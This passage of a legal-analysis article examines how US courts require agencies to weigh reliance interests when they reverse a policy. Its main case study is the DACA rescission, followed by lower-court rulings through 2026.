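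The requirement that reliance be widely shared is the least convincing, because a town that has borrowed heavily to build a bus line around a federal program has relied on it just as much if no other town did the same. Wide sharing makes more sense as evidence of what an agency could foresee than as a condition. The requirement that reliance involve money or property also excludes some serious losses. Vester draws it partly from *Dobbs* (2022), the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, in which the justices asked for "very concrete" reliance before they would keep one of their own precedents. But a family that has arranged a disabled relative's care around a program may own nothing that proves its reliance.

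*Administrative Reliance* (Damon-Feng, 2024) is more concerned with who uses the doctrine. Almost any federal policy affects a state's budget. If that is enough to invoke reliance, a state whose preferred party has lost the White House can challenge the new president's reversals one after another, and judges end up making decisions that belong to the executive. Damon-Feng proposes a threshold test that favors people with concrete expectations arising from a right, status or benefit that an agency granted. *Interrogation of Regents and Administrative Reliance Interests* (2026), a note in the Fordham Law Review, similarly warns that the 2020 decision and later rulings have "opened the floodgates" to more searching and potentially activist review.

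An advantage of Damon-Feng's test is that an agency can usually tell from its own files whom it has given a permit or a status. The test would probably cover the car dealers, whom the department had told in writing that they owed no overtime, and would probably rank the states and Nielsen much lower. Vester agrees that some people are too indirectly affected to have a claim, and both insist on concreteness. But Damon-Feng thinks the expectation should come from something the agency gave the person, while Vester thinks it is enough that the agency could see the person relying.

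Rookard's *Misplaced Reliance* (2023), as Vester reports it, makes a more basic objection, that courts treat all reliance alike, whoever asserts it. Rookard separates reliance from fair notice, as Vester does, and argues that the Court built its reliance doctrine largely out of due process materials that belong to fair notice. Without those materials, he argues, "the whole edifice" comes down, which he would welcome. The strongest argument for this view is that a regulated company would lose very little, because fair notice would still protect it from surprise penalties and the agency would still have its ordinary duty to give reasons. Among a policy's beneficiaries, he would have agencies consider only those it was intended to help.

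Rookard is right about where the doctrine came from, but *Encino Motorcars* suggests that it no longer needs that basis. Kennedy mentioned the risk of liability, admitted that the safe harbor might remove it, and still found the agency's explanation inadequate. The dealers' need to rebuild their pay plans was a separate reason, of a kind that a city or a union might also give. The test of intention is also hard to apply. Vester points out that contract lawyers have long struggled with a similar distinction between intended and incidental beneficiaries, which one group of scholars calls "an analytic mess". In the census case, officials and challengers could have argued for years about whether Congress intended the count to help audience researchers.

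Officials are safest if they look beyond the people their agency deals with directly, because the 2020 decision also discussed families, schools and employers. Considering these groups adds little burden, since the agency can still decide that their reliance is weak or that the change matters more.

### What to put on the record

Kennedy did not set a standard of proof. The closest thing to one is Ginsburg's view that a more detailed comment calls for a more detailed answer. Bridgens advises private parties to build the administrative record themselves, because courts review that record. The Army Corps of Engineers, which issued Mingo Logan's permit, has a regulation requiring it to consider, before it revokes a permit, the effect on "plans, investments and actions" that the holder has reasonably made in reliance on it. The EPA was acting under a separate power, but the phrase is still a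 useful guide to what counts as reliance.

| Evidence | What to record | The reply to prepare for |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Signing date, length, the terms that assume the policy, the cost of renegotiating | The contract expires soon or allows for a change in the law |
| Investments | Invoices, loans, the part of the cost not yet recovered, resale value | The buyer needed the equipment anyway |
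| Training and hiring | Number of people, fees, time spent | The skills are just as useful under the new policy |
| Moves | Lease or mortgage, job given up, children's schools | The family moved for other reasons |
| Forgone alternatives | The option turned down, papers from the time, whether it is still open | The claim is hindsight |
| Dates | When the policy began, when each step took place, when the first warning came | The person acted after learning that a change was likely |

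The last two rows are easy to neglect. People who cannot say what they would have done without the old policy have shown only that the new one is unwelcome, and the dates show whether the old policy could have influenced their decision. Individuals, like companies, can supply this kind of proof. *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (Savage, 2021), a note on the 2020 case, reports that the immigrants in the program owned more than 56,000 homes and paid over $565 million a year on their mortgages. A trade association, union or city can add facts that individuals don't know, such as how many people are in the same position.

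Officials can identify the direct recipients from applications, permit files and payment records, and other agencies may know who uses the program's results. An agency can also publish its plan to withdraw the policy and ask specifically what people have done because of the policy.

In 2008, a dealership could have addressed the points in Ginsburg's later footnote by telling the department that it employed twelve service advisors under agreements signed since 2004. Five of them earned less than half their pay on commission, so the separate exemption would not cover them. The dealership could have explained that it chose those terms over hourly pay because of the 1987 handbook, and attached the offer it rejected. It could also have stated the yearly cost of paying overtime, which the safe harbor would not reduce because it protects only past conduct. The department could still have adopted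 the 2011 rule, but it would have had to explain why overtime for those five people was worth the expense.

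## Weighing the reliance and looking for a gentler way: the DACA rescission

The Supreme Court set out the rest of the reliance assessment in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the case about DACA, a program for immigrants who had arrived in the United States as children. The government lost by five votes to four, although both sides agreed that it had the power to end the program.

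### The program and its cancellation

In June 2012 Janet Napolitano, President Obama's Secretary of Homeland Security, created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) in a three-page memorandum. Applicants had to be under 31, have come to the United States before they turned 16 and have lived there continuously since 2007. They had to be students, high school graduates or honorably discharged veterans, with no serious criminal convictions. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave those who qualified two years of protection from deportation, which lawyers call forbearance, and they could apply to renew it. Under older regulations, people with this kind of relief could also get work permits and qualify for Social Security and Medicare. About 700,000 people received DACA.

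Napolitano explained that these young people had not meant to break the law and knew no other country as home. She also included a disclaimer, meaning a statement that a policy creates no rights or may change at any time. In hers, she wrote that the memorandum conferred no substantive right or immigration status because only Congress could do that.

In 2014 DHS tried to offer similar relief to as many as 4.3 million parents of citizens and permanent residents. Texas and 25 other states sued, and a federal judge blocked the plan. The Fifth Circuit upheld his order, finding that immigration law did not let DHS make so many people eligible for work permits and public benefits. The Supreme Court split evenly in 2016, which left the Fifth Circuit's ruling in place.

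Jeff Sessions, President Trump's first Attorney General, advised DHS in September 2017 that DACA had the same legal defects. Elaine Duke, the Acting Secretary, ended the program the next day. She stopped accepting new applicants but ordered a wind-down, a phased end that gives people time to adjust. Recipients whose DACA would run out within six months could renew it once more for two years. Other recipients would lose it when it ran out.

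Duke's cut-off could treat similar people very differently. Under the rescission she issued on September 5, 2017, a recipient whose two-year term ended in February 2018 could renew until 2020, but one whose term ended in April 2018 would lose both the work permit and the protection from deportation that month. Duke had arranged the wind-down to help DHS with "administrative complexities", so the cut-off didn't depend on circumstances such as being halfway through a nursing degree.

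DACA recipients, several states, the University of California and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People sued. Early in 2018, federal judges in California and New York ordered DHS to keep accepting renewals. A judge in Washington ruled that Duke had not adequately explained the rescission and gave DHS 90 days to provide a better explanation. Kirstjen Nielsen, who had succeeded Duke, responded that June with her own memorandum.

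### The option Duke passed over

The government first argued that no court could review Duke's decision. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners had asked the FDA to act against states that used certain drugs in executions, and the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. The government argued that DACA was the same kind of refusal. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, disagreed because DHS had invited applications, judged them by a standard process and sent each applicant a formal notice of the result, and successful applicants gained access to benefits. Courts could therefore review the decision to end the program.

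The challengers also wanted the Court to reject Sessions's view that DACA was illegal, but Roberts did not rule on it. Under the immigration statute, the Attorney General's rulings on questions of law bind the Secretary, and the challengers had not addressed how that affected their case. So Roberts took Sessions's conclusion as given and asked what Duke could still decide.

Sessions's conclusion had left Duke the option of keeping forbearance while withdrawing the benefits. The Fifth Circuit had objected to the work permits and public benefits, and stressed that nothing in its ruling required DHS to deport anyone. Sessions had adopted that court's reasoning. His conclusion explained why DHS should stop offering benefits, but not why it should stop protecting people from deportation, which was the main purpose of DACA. The regulators in *State Farm* had made the same mistake when they dropped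 a rule without considering whether to require airbags. Roberts added that the benefits came from a separate regulation, which DHS could have amended without changing Napolitano's memorandum.

The government replied that DHS could reasonably see forbearance and benefits as linked. "Perhaps," Roberts wrote, but Duke had not discussed that link. Justice Thomas, whose dissent Justices Alito and Gorsuch joined, thought that separating the two would be harder than Roberts supposed. DHS would have had to rewrite several regulations and explain why DACA recipients should lose benefits that other people with deferred action kept, and someone would probably have sued over that too. Duke could reasonably have rejected the option on these grounds, but she did not cite them.

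Roberts held that this omission alone made the rescission arbitrary, so the challengers would have won without the reliance argument. He ruled that Duke's failure to address reliance was a separate defect.

### What the challengers said they would lose

The government argued that Duke did not need to consider reliance, and did not claim that she had. Roberts answered that because DHS was changing an existing policy, it had to assess whether people had relied on DACA, determine whether their reliance was significant, and weigh it against competing policy concerns.

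The challengers wrote that recipients had enrolled in degree programs, started careers and businesses, bought homes, married and had children because of DACA. They argued that ending the program would also harm recipients' families, their employers, and the schools where they studied and taught. Most of the estimates below come from the challengers' briefs, but the cost of replacing workers comes from a brief that 143 businesses filed.

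| Claimed loss | Who would bear it |
|---|---|
| 200,000 children with US citizenship affected | Recipients' families |
| $6.3 billion to hire and train replacements | Employers |
| $215 billion in economic activity over ten years | The economy as a whole |
| $60 billion in federal tax over ten years | The federal government |
| $1.25 billion a year in state and local tax | States and local governments |

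Roberts called these concerns noteworthy but did not check the figures, since that was DHS's job. If Duke's staff had checked them, they would have found that only some measure reliance.

The $6.3 billion comes closest to measuring reliance. Employers had hired and trained people whose work permits they expected to last, and would have lost part of what they spent. The figure averages $9,000 for each of the 700,000 recipients. But it is an estimate of what replacing workers would cost, not of what employers had already spent on training them, and some of those workers would have changed jobs anyway.

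The $215 billion comes to about $30,700 a year for each recipient. It is mostly the projected value of work people would no longer do, and nobody had spent that money expecting DACA to continue. DHS might still have had to consider it as an ordinary cost of the rescission. The same goes for the tax figures, because a state collects less tax when people stop working, whether or not it planned around DACA. A state would have a better reliance claim if it had paid to train teachers who then lost their permits. The lost taxes are probably also part of the lost economic activity, so adding up the table would count some losses twice.

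The 200,000 children had not made choices because of DACA, and some were probably born before it existed, but they would live with the results of their parents' choices. Although families, schools and employers were at most regulatory beneficiaries, Roberts still listed them among those whose losses DHS might need to consider.

The challengers were loose about which losses came from reliance, but this did not hurt them in court because Duke had not considered any of the losses. An agency that had considered them could have replied, for each group, that the loss was real but had little to do with reliance.

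### Two-year terms and a disclaimer

The government and Thomas argued that recipients could have no legally recognized reliance interest in DACA because Napolitano had written that the program conferred no substantive rights and DHS granted it for only two years at a time. Roberts replied that neither the government nor Thomas had cited any authority showing that these features automatically rule out reliance interests. He thought they were "surely pertinent" to how strong the reliance was, but DHS had to judge that first, subject to the usual court review.

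A good deal of history supported Thomas's position. An immigration field manual from 2006 described deferred action as conferring "no protection or benefit". When DACA began, DHS announced that it could end anyone's deferred action at any time. During the litigation over the program for parents, its lawyers told the Supreme Court that DHS could revoke deferred action without notice. Anyone who had followed all this would have known DACA was precarious.

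But people who know an arrangement is precarious still have to plan. Most American workers can lose their jobs at any time, and they take out mortgages anyway. DHS had also given recipients reason to plan by asking them to apply, telling them what it required and letting them renew. Roberts's approach also has a practical argument in its favor, because if a disclaimer ruled out reliance altogether, agencies could put one in every document and never have to consider reliance again.

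The two-year term matters much more for some plans than for others. A recipient who began a one-year course just after renewing had good reason to expect to finish it, while one who signed a thirty-year mortgage was counting on fourteen more renewals that nobody had promised. To judge how serious the reliance was, Duke would have had to ask what people had planned and for how long, and she might well have concluded that the longest plans deserved the least weight.

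This treatment of the disclaimer can be reconciled with the 2025 vaping case, in which hedged guidance defeated the manufacturers' claim, because the agencies hedged different things. The FDA was vague about what it would demand, whereas Napolitano left no doubt about who qualified for DACA or what they would receive. Her disclaimer concerned their rights, and the two-year term concerned how long they could count on the program.

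### Ending the program more gently

DHS could still have ended DACA after assessing the reliance. Roberts said it might have found that recipients were not justified in relying on a program with such clear limits, or that reliance on benefits it considered unlawful deserved little or no weight. Even if it found the reliance serious, it might have decided that other interests outweighed it. He wrote that "making that difficult decision was the agency's job".

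He also suggested ways to soften the loss. Duke could have allowed a longer period for renewals so that people had time to reorganize their lives. She could have set later end dates for people partway through a commitment such as a degree, military service or medical treatment. Or she could have told immigration officers to consider reliance when deciding whether to deport each person.

A longer renewal period is easy to run, but it extends work permits that the Attorney General considered illegal, and it helps people with no plans at stake as much as those who have them. Later end dates would go to those with the most to lose, but officials would have to check enrollment records and doctors' letters. Instructing officers raises the fewest legal problems, because they already decide individual cases, but it would not let anyone keep a job.

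Roberts stressed that DHS did not have to adopt any of these ideas or explore every imaginable alternative. But Duke had taken DHS's own convenience into account in the wind-down, and she should have considered whether to accommodate the recipients' needs too. The opinion does not say how many alternatives an agency has to discuss. Officials would be wise to cover at least the obvious ones, since a judge can easily think of them later.

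A fairly short explanation might have satisfied the Court on reliance. Duke could have written that hundreds of thousands of people had studied, taken jobs and started families while they had DACA. She could have reasoned that the two-year terms made it unwise to count on the program for decades but not for the length of a degree, and extended students' permits until graduation or a fixed date, whichever came first. She could then have explained that homeowners and employers would have to bear their losses because the Attorney General had found the benefits illegal. She would also have needed a paragraph on whether to keep forbearance. She could still have ended DACA, only a little later for some students.

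### Thomas's objection that DACA was illegal

Thomas thought DHS had no reason to discuss reliance. He considered DACA unlawful from the start, because Congress had never given DHS the power to create it and DHS had adopted it without inviting public comment. He argued that no amount of reliance could justify continuing such a program, and that a court would have to strike down any attempt to keep it for that reason.

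He also worried about the incentives. An outgoing administration could adopt an unlawful policy by memorandum, and its successor would have to keep running it until the courts accepted its reasons for ending the policy. Agencies might also become less willing to grant deferred action if they could not easily withdraw it.

Roberts answered Thomas that Attorney General Sessions had addressed only the benefits, and that nothing in Sessions's reasoning ruled out keeping forbearance or giving some people more time. The government had not argued that accommodating recipients would be illegal. After consulting the Attorney General's office, DHS had let some of them renew for two more years.

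Thomas dismissed this last point in a footnote, writing that whether the wind-down was lawful was a separate question from whether DHS had to consider reliance before ending an unlawful program. The questions are separate, but DHS had already extended permits for its own convenience, and it is hard to see why the law would have stopped it from even considering an extension for a student or a soldier.

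His argument was stronger for the benefits themselves. Reliance cannot give an agency a power that Congress has withheld, and Roberts accepted that DHS might give no weight to reliance on unlawful benefits. If the Court had held the whole program illegal, including forbearance, DHS would have had to decide only how quickly to end it.

The incentives are probably not as bad as Thomas feared, since a new administration only has to explain adequately in writing who relied on the old policy and why the change is worth the disruption. Delay is a bigger problem, because the litigation over Duke's memorandum lasted almost three years. Alito complained in a separate opinion that the courts had kept DACA in place for an entire presidential term without holding that the government could not end it.

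### Kavanaugh and the Nielsen memorandum

Justice Kavanaugh accepted the duty to weigh reliance, which he had wanted the EPA to observe in *Mingo Logan*, but he thought DHS had met it in June 2018. In her memorandum that month, Nielsen repeated that DACA was illegal and added that, even if it was not, its legality was too doubtful to justify keeping it. She also objected on policy grounds, arguing among other things that Congress should decide on relief for a whole class of immigrants. In the last paragraph she acknowledged the "asserted reliance interests" and concluded that they did not outweigh her other reasons.

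Roberts would not consider Nielsen's memorandum. A court judges a decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. If those reasons are inadequate, the agency can explain them more fully or make a new decision, with new reasons and whatever procedure that requires. Nielsen had left Duke's decision in place and explained it further, so she could elaborate on Duke's only reason, that DACA was unlawful, but could not add new ones.

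Kavanaugh replied that the rule against after-the-fact reasons exists to stop lawyers from inventing them in court, and does not apply to a Cabinet secretary's official memorandum. He found it odd to ignore Nielsen's explanation and then send the case back so that her department could explain itself. Roberts wrote that the problem was "the timing, not the speaker". He reasoned that requiring an agency to make a new decision lets the public respond, gives people more confidence that the stated reasons are the real ones, and spares courts from reviewing reasons that keep changing.

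The timing matters for reliance, though the rule can look like a formality because Nielsen could have avoided the difficulty by declaring that she was rescinding DACA anew. An official who first considers people's losses while defending a decision in court has little incentive to let those losses change it, and Nielsen left Duke's decision unchanged.

Because the Court excluded Nielsen's memorandum, it never ruled on whether one paragraph about reliance was enough. Kavanaugh thought it was. *Encino Motorcars* suggests some doubt, because the Labor Department lost that case after writing that it had "carefully considered" the comments. Nielsen did at least name the concerns she thought more important than reliance.

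### What DHS did next

The Court upheld the Washington judge's order setting Duke's decision aside and returned the matter to DHS "so that it may consider the problem anew". Eight justices rejected the challengers' other claim, that hostility to Latinos had motivated the rescission, while Justice Sotomayor would have let that claim go forward. Justice Kavanaugh predicted that DHS could relabel Nielsen's memorandum, perhaps add some detail, and lose only a little time.

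DHS never reached that point. In July 2020 Chad Wolf, then Acting Secretary, announced that DHS would reject new applicants and renew existing grants for one year instead of two while he reconsidered the program. He did address reliance, reasoning that people who had never held DACA had little or none. In November a federal judge in New York ruled that Wolf had not been lawfully serving as Acting Secretary, and in December the judge ordered DHS to accept new applications and return to two-year terms. Joe Biden became president the next month and directed DHS to preserve DACA.

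The delay therefore mattered more than Kavanaugh expected. The Court had left DHS free to end the program, but by the time the litigation over Wolf's changes ended, the administration that wanted to end it was about to leave office.

In 2022 DHS replaced Napolitano's memorandum with a regulation that kept nearly all of its terms. It took public comments first, which dealt with one of Thomas's objections. His other objection, that Congress had never authorized the program, was already at issue in a lawsuit Texas had filed in 2018 to end DACA. Judge Andrew Hanen had ruled the original program illegal in July 2021. In September 2023 he extended the ruling to the regulation but allowed current recipients to keep their status, according to CLINIC, a Catholic network of immigration lawyers.

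The Fifth Circuit largely agreed with him in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service (2025) summarizes the ruling as holding that DACA and the 2022 regulation are unlawful, but that the policy can continue if DHS separates it from work permits. The judges confined the injunction to Texas and, for now, left current recipients unaffected in every state. DACA in Texas may therefore end up offering protection from deportation without work permits, the arrangement that the Supreme Court had faulted Duke for not considering.

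### DACA in late 2026

Neither side took the Fifth Circuit's ruling to the Supreme Court, and Hanen has to write an order to carry it out. In September 2025 the government proposed to start taking new applicants, who would get two-year work permits everywhere except Texas (The Texas Tribune, 2025). It also wants recipients already in Texas to lose their permits by a set date. According to *Current Status of DACA* (2026), a briefing from the immigrant advocacy group Forum Together, DHS could give as little as ten days' notice of that date, much less than Duke's wind-down gave.

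Texas has 82,410 DACA recipients. The Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund, which represents 22 recipients in the case, wants a longer transition that respects the reliance interests "identified by the Supreme Court". That phrase overstates the 2020 decision, in which the Court listed the losses that the challengers claimed and told DHS to assess them. The duty the Court enforced also applies to agencies, but Hanen is a judge deciding how to carry out another court's ruling. He still has to choose a date, though, and he can consider what recipients are in the middle of doing.

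*Texas DACA recipients fearful as protected status expires* (Santos Cid, 2026) describes Itzayana Mondragón, one of the people waiting for Hanen's order. She came from Mexico at six months old and has held DACA for ten years. She is 26, a nurse and the mother of two small children, and about two years ago she and her husband bought a three-acre farm outside Austin. An official might give the farm less weight than her job because she bought it after Hanen had twice ruled DACA illegal. She could answer that DHS kept running the program after both rulings and had written it into a regulation in 2022.

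Hanen had issued no new order by July 1, 2026. Meanwhile the program is shrinking. Forum Together counted 495,320 recipients at the end of 2025, about 38,000 fewer than a year earlier, and DHS was processing only renewals. Renewals took about 15 days on average in the 2025 fiscal year. By October 2026 the median wait was seven months, according to CBS News' *DACA renewal applications face record delays, costing some their jobs*. The government says it has enhanced its screening.

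DHS can weaken DACA in this way without rescinding it. A slow queue is hard to challenge on reliance grounds because DHS has not announced that it will stop renewals. The APA lets people sue over unreasonable delay, but such a claim depends on how long the agency has taken, not on how much applicants relied on prompt renewal.

Other changes have been more explicit. In April 2026 the Board of Immigration Appeals, whose decisions bind immigration judges, ruled that holding DACA does not by itself stop deportation proceedings, although the government still cannot deport people while they hold it. In June the administration proposed a rule that would make it harder for DACA recipients to get or renew work permits (Schneider, 2026, *Trump administration's proposed rule would limit some immigrants' ability to legally work*). A formal proposal at least lets recipients put their training, mortgages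 and family arrangements on the record before DHS decides.

In November Markwayne Mullin, the current Secretary of Homeland Security, mentioned a possible path to green cards for DACA recipients, according to The Korea Daily's *DACA Pathway to Green Card* (2026). Such a path would need legislation. Thomas counted more than two dozen bills between 2001 and 2011 that would have given lawful status to people who arrived as children, and Congress passed none of them.

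## What courts have accepted and rejected since 2020

The DACA ruling left lower courts to decide how much an agency must write about reliance. Vester read every published decision that cited the ruling before late January 2024 and found that judges of all political leanings had become more demanding when agencies change course. Higher courts later undid some of the best-known decisions, usually for reasons unrelated to reliance.

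### Agencies that wrote nothing

An agency that never mentions reliance has little to defend in court. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the federal law on union bargaining, had this problem in a dispute about ships' officers. A maritime union had bargained with shipowners for decades on behalf of licensed deck officers. In 2017 and 2018 it asked for information about the officers' treatment, and the owners refused. The law protects employees but not supervisors, and under the board's earlier policy that exclusion covered only workers who actually were supervisors. The board now decided that it was enough for the owners to have reasonably believed the officers were supervisors, even though the owners had recognized the union and signed a contract with it.

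In *International Organization of Masters v. NLRB* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington overturned that decision because the board had not acknowledged the union's reliance on the earlier policy. The court thought the new test could easily upset established bargaining relationships, and noted that the board had given nobody a chance to comment or offer evidence. The union was a regulatory beneficiary, since it gained from a duty the law places on employers. Vester considers the union's claim an easy one because its reliance took the form of contracts, which a board that exists to encourage collective bargaining should have noticed.

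The Commerce Department made the same mistake during the 2020 census. In April it announced a longer schedule because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In August, Secretary Ross issued a press release that shortened the schedule, citing a statutory deadline. Cities, counties and public-interest groups had been advertising the longer schedule to residents. In *National Urban League v. Ross* (2020), Judge Lucy Koh ruled for them, and the Ninth Circuit agreed that the department had ignored their reliance and considered no alternatives. Koh accepted that the deadline bound the department, but thought it could have kept to the April plan while trying in good faith to meet the deadline.

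Vester doubts that publicizing a date is enough to show reliance on it. He thinks the local governments had a better claim because they had spent money on promotion and needed an accurate count to get federal grants, such as the $108 million the Seattle region received for transit in 2019. The promotion money is the clearer example of reliance, since a city would have used the census figures under either schedule. The Supreme Court suspended Koh's order that October without giving reasons, and the count ended within days.

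### Ending "Remain in Mexico" twice

The most contested case concerned the Migrant Protection Protocols, often called "Remain in Mexico", which Nielsen announced in December 2018. Under the program, DHS sent many migrants, including asylum seekers, back to Mexico while immigration courts decided their cases. On June 1, 2021, President Biden's Secretary of Homeland Security, Alejandro Mayorkas, ended it in a seven-page memorandum, writing that it had not improved border management enough to justify its burdens.

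Texas and Missouri sued. In August a federal judge in Texas ruled that Mayorkas had ignored the states' reliance and had not seriously considered anything short of ending the program completely. The judge ordered DHS to run the program in good faith or make a new decision that complied with the law. DHS appealed, and on October 29 Mayorkas issued two more memoranda that ended the program again, with much fuller reasons. In *Texas v. Biden* (2021), the Fifth Circuit refused to treat these as a new decision and reviewed only the June decision. It held that Mayorkas's failure to address reliance in June was enough by itself to make that decision unlawful.

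The Supreme Court reversed that judgment in June 2022. It held that the Fifth Circuit had misread the immigration statute, which did not oblige DHS to keep the program. It also held that Mayorkas, unlike Nielsen in the DACA case, had made a new decision in October, which the lower courts should have reviewed. The justices did not rule on whether he had properly considered reliance.

In the October documents, DHS responded that the states could not have relied heavily on the program because it had operated for only a short time and had covered a small percentage of migrants. It also considered keeping a modified version, but concluded that this would not fix the basic problems. Vester thinks the discussion was brief but more than enough. The Texas judge disagreed when the case came back to him, replying that DACA had also existed for only a short time (Fishman 2023, *SCOTUS Explains How to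 End Biden's Immigration Programs*).

That comparison is less persuasive than it seems, because Duke had not considered reliance at all, whereas Mayorkas had considered it and judged it weak. A court applying arbitrary-and-capricious review should ask whether his judgment was reasonable, and it is reasonable to count a program's short life against reliance. Still, the October memorandum counts as a success on reliance only in Vester's opinion. The Supreme Court never reached the question, and the trial judge who decided it ruled against DHS.

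Texas's evidence was also weak. It had an agreement with DHS recording that changes in immigration policy hurt the state most "where its budget has been set months or years in advance". But neither the trial court nor the Fifth Circuit identified a budget item that Texas had set because of the program. They treated a cost large enough to let the state sue as though it were reliance. If Texas had closed a shelter because it expected fewer arrivals, the expense of reopening it would be a reliance loss, while higher spending on public services after the change would be an ordinary cost. Vester thinks the state could have supplied the details if the judges had asked.

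In 2022 another Texas judge struck down Mayorkas's guidelines on which immigrants to arrest and detain, partly because DHS had not considered the states' reliance on mandatory detention. The Supreme Court reversed him in 2023 because the states had no standing to sue. Fishman, who writes for the Center for Immigration Studies, a group that favors less immigration, argues that the reasoning of both Texas decisions survives. Other judges may still find that reasoning persuasive, but a reversed judgment carries little authority.

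### Answers that satisfied a court

The most lenient statement of the duty comes from *MediNatura v. FDA*. In 2019 the FDA withdrew 1988 guidance that had let companies sell homeopathic medicines without its approval, and one manufacturer sued. A federal court in Washington ruled for the FDA, writing in a passage Fishman quotes that the Supreme Court's precedents on reliance do "not set a high bar". It noted that DHS lost the DACA case after ignoring reliance entirely, and that the Labor Department lost *Encino Motorcars* after giving almost no reasons for its new rule.

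Under the court's reading, an agency must acknowledge the reliance and give a real reason for going ahead anyway. In *Encino Motorcars*, the Labor Department had only acknowledged the reliance. This reading fits both Supreme Court decisions and leaves agencies plenty of room. It allows a short explanation, though probably not a single sentence declaring that the agency has considered everything.

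In 2020 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission narrowed the definition of the power producers that qualify for certain advantages under a federal statute. Solar companies complained that it had given too little thought to their reliance on the old definition. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the commission because it had acknowledged the companies' reliance and exempted some existing facilities from the new rule. An exemption of this kind takes little away from the new policy when the group is small and easy to identify.

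Judges have disagreed about how long a policy must last before anyone can rely on it. In *Ohio v. Becerra*, a federal judge thought reliance arguments were unlikely to defeat the repeal of a rule less than two years old. Yet the census plan had existed for only three and a half months. In 2023 another federal appeals court said that agencies will probably have to explain more when people are still relying on a policy than when their reliance has faded.

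Length of time is at best a rough guide to the strength of reliance. A city can spend its whole promotion budget in a month because of a policy, while a company may hardly notice a policy for ten years and change nothing in response. Fishman advises agencies to consider all reliance, however recent. This is sound advice even for officials who think the courts have gone too far, because addressing reliance in a few paragraphs takes much less time than a lawsuit.

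### Young immigrants waiting for visas

In 1990 Congress created Special Immigrant Juvenile classification for young people whom a parent has abused, neglected or abandoned. They must be unmarried and under 21, and a state court must find that returning to their home country would not be in their best interest. The classification lets them apply for a green card, but only once a visa is available, and by March 2025 more than 150,000 were waiting. In 2022 U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that handles immigration applications, began automatically considering them for four years of deferred action, with the chance of a work permit. Those who later sued estimated that about 200,000 people received deferred action.

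In April 2025 USCIS stopped granting this protection without announcing it. On June 6 it announced that the policy was over and recipients could not renew. It argued that Congress had never expressly authorized the policy, that gang members had exploited the classification, that officers needed to vet people more fully, and that the policy had attracted more petitions.

Judge Komitee (2025), in *A.C.R. v. Noem*, suspended the rescission of the deferred action policy for special immigrant juveniles that November. Officials had mentioned neither reliance nor any alternative in the public notice or in an internal memorandum of the same day. USCIS had itself cited the young people's reliance as a reason for adopting the policy in 2022, which made the omission hard to excuse. According to Mehta and Box, in *Deferred Action for Special Immigrant Juveniles Survives Trump's Attempts to Eliminate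 It*, the government argued that an agency need not consider reliance on a policy it credibly believes to be unconstitutional, and that the reliance was not serious anyway. Komitee rejected both arguments. Like DACA recipients, these young people might have enrolled in courses or started careers, and the effects of ending the policy would reach their families, schools and employers.

He also accepted that the policy's doubtful legality was probably enough reason for USCIS to try to end it. The Adirondack Daily Enterprise (2025) reports that President Trump appointed him, so his ruling, at least, doesn't fit the complaint that judges use reliance to obstruct presidents they oppose.

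His order gave the young people less than they had asked for. USCIS had to resume considering them automatically, but ILRC (2026), a resource center for immigration lawyers, explains that most of them did not get back the old guidance, which had counted their approved petitions heavily in their favor. It returned only for people whose petitions USCIS had approved between April 7 and June 5, 2025, while it was ignoring its own policy. KIND (2026), which represents immigrant children, adds that people renewing their protection also faced the less favorable standard. The plaintiffs appealed on that point in February 2026.

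A few days later the government told Komitee that it intended to revisit the program, and in April it ended the policy again. USCIS's *Special Immigrant Juvenile Classification and Deferred Action* (2026) includes a section headed "Reliance Interest Analysis" that covers different groups separately. The agency accepted that some young people had petitioned only because they expected deferred action, a work permit and the chance to go to school or get a driver's license. It therefore gave 30 days' notice and kept the 2022 policy for every petition filed before May 10, 2026.

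Officials were less convincing about people who had not yet petitioned. They reasoned that these people had not spent anything in reliance on the policy, because a mistreated child would go to a juvenile court whether or not deferred action was available. But they also complained in the memorandum that the policy had probably increased the number of petitions. If so, some people had gone to court because of it, and they would have incurred legal costs before filing anything with USCIS. The 30 days would help someone who already had a state-court order, which each petition must include, but not someone whose hearing was three months away. An exemption for anyone with a pending court case would have been fairer.

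### Cases that reliance could not decide

Reliance also came up in the Ninth Circuit's decision on Temporary Protected Status for Venezuelans and Haitians. In January 2025 Mayorkas extended the Venezuelans' status to October 2026. Noem, his successor, canceled the extension within days of taking office and then moved to end the status. Judge Wardlaw (2026), in *National TPS Alliance v. Noem*, ruled that the statute gave Noem no power to cancel an extension, and so did not need to decide whether Noem had reasoned adequately.

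Judge Mendoza, joined on this point by Wardlaw, wrote separately that Noem had also acted arbitrarily, partly because she had dismissed the Venezuelans' reliance as "negligible" without explaining why. Some of them held permits printed with the October 2026 date. A dated permit is strong evidence of reliance, because the holder and any employer can plan around the date. The government did not contest the part of the lower court's order that preserved permits issued by February 5, 2025.

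Mendoza's view will probably help few people with this status. His comments on reliance were not part of the court's holding, and in *Mullin v. Doe* (June 2026) the Supreme Court barred all but constitutional challenges to terminations of the status. Mendoza had argued that the bar on review does not cover cancelling an extension, but that distinction now looks much harder to defend.

In 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington set another limit in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*. The Internal Revenue Service had agreed to give immigration officials some taxpayers' addresses, and the challengers objected that it had changed its reading of the law without explanation. The court held that the statute clearly allowed the sharing. Since the end of *Chevron* deference, judges decide for themselves what a statute means, so the court saw no point in asking the agency to explain a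 reading the judges already thought correct.

Reed Shaw, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, argues in Notice & Comment's *The Change-in-Position Doctrine After Centro de Trabajadores (D.C. Cir.)* that the ruling is narrow. Even when a statute dictates what an agency must do, the agency may have some choice about how and when to do it, and it must still consider reliance when making that choice. This is consistent with the DACA decision, in which Roberts assumed that the benefits were illegal and still faulted Duke for the way she ended them. But where Congress has left no choice about timing either, the agency has nothing to weigh.

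### What a loss costs the agency

When an agency loses on reliance, the court sends the decision back rather than awarding damages, and the agency usually has to keep running the old policy, at least in part, until it gives a better explanation.

| Policy | First attempt to end it | Setback in court | What the agency did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | September 2017 | Early 2018, then the Supreme Court in June 2020 | Limited the program in July 2020, until a judge reversed the limits that December |
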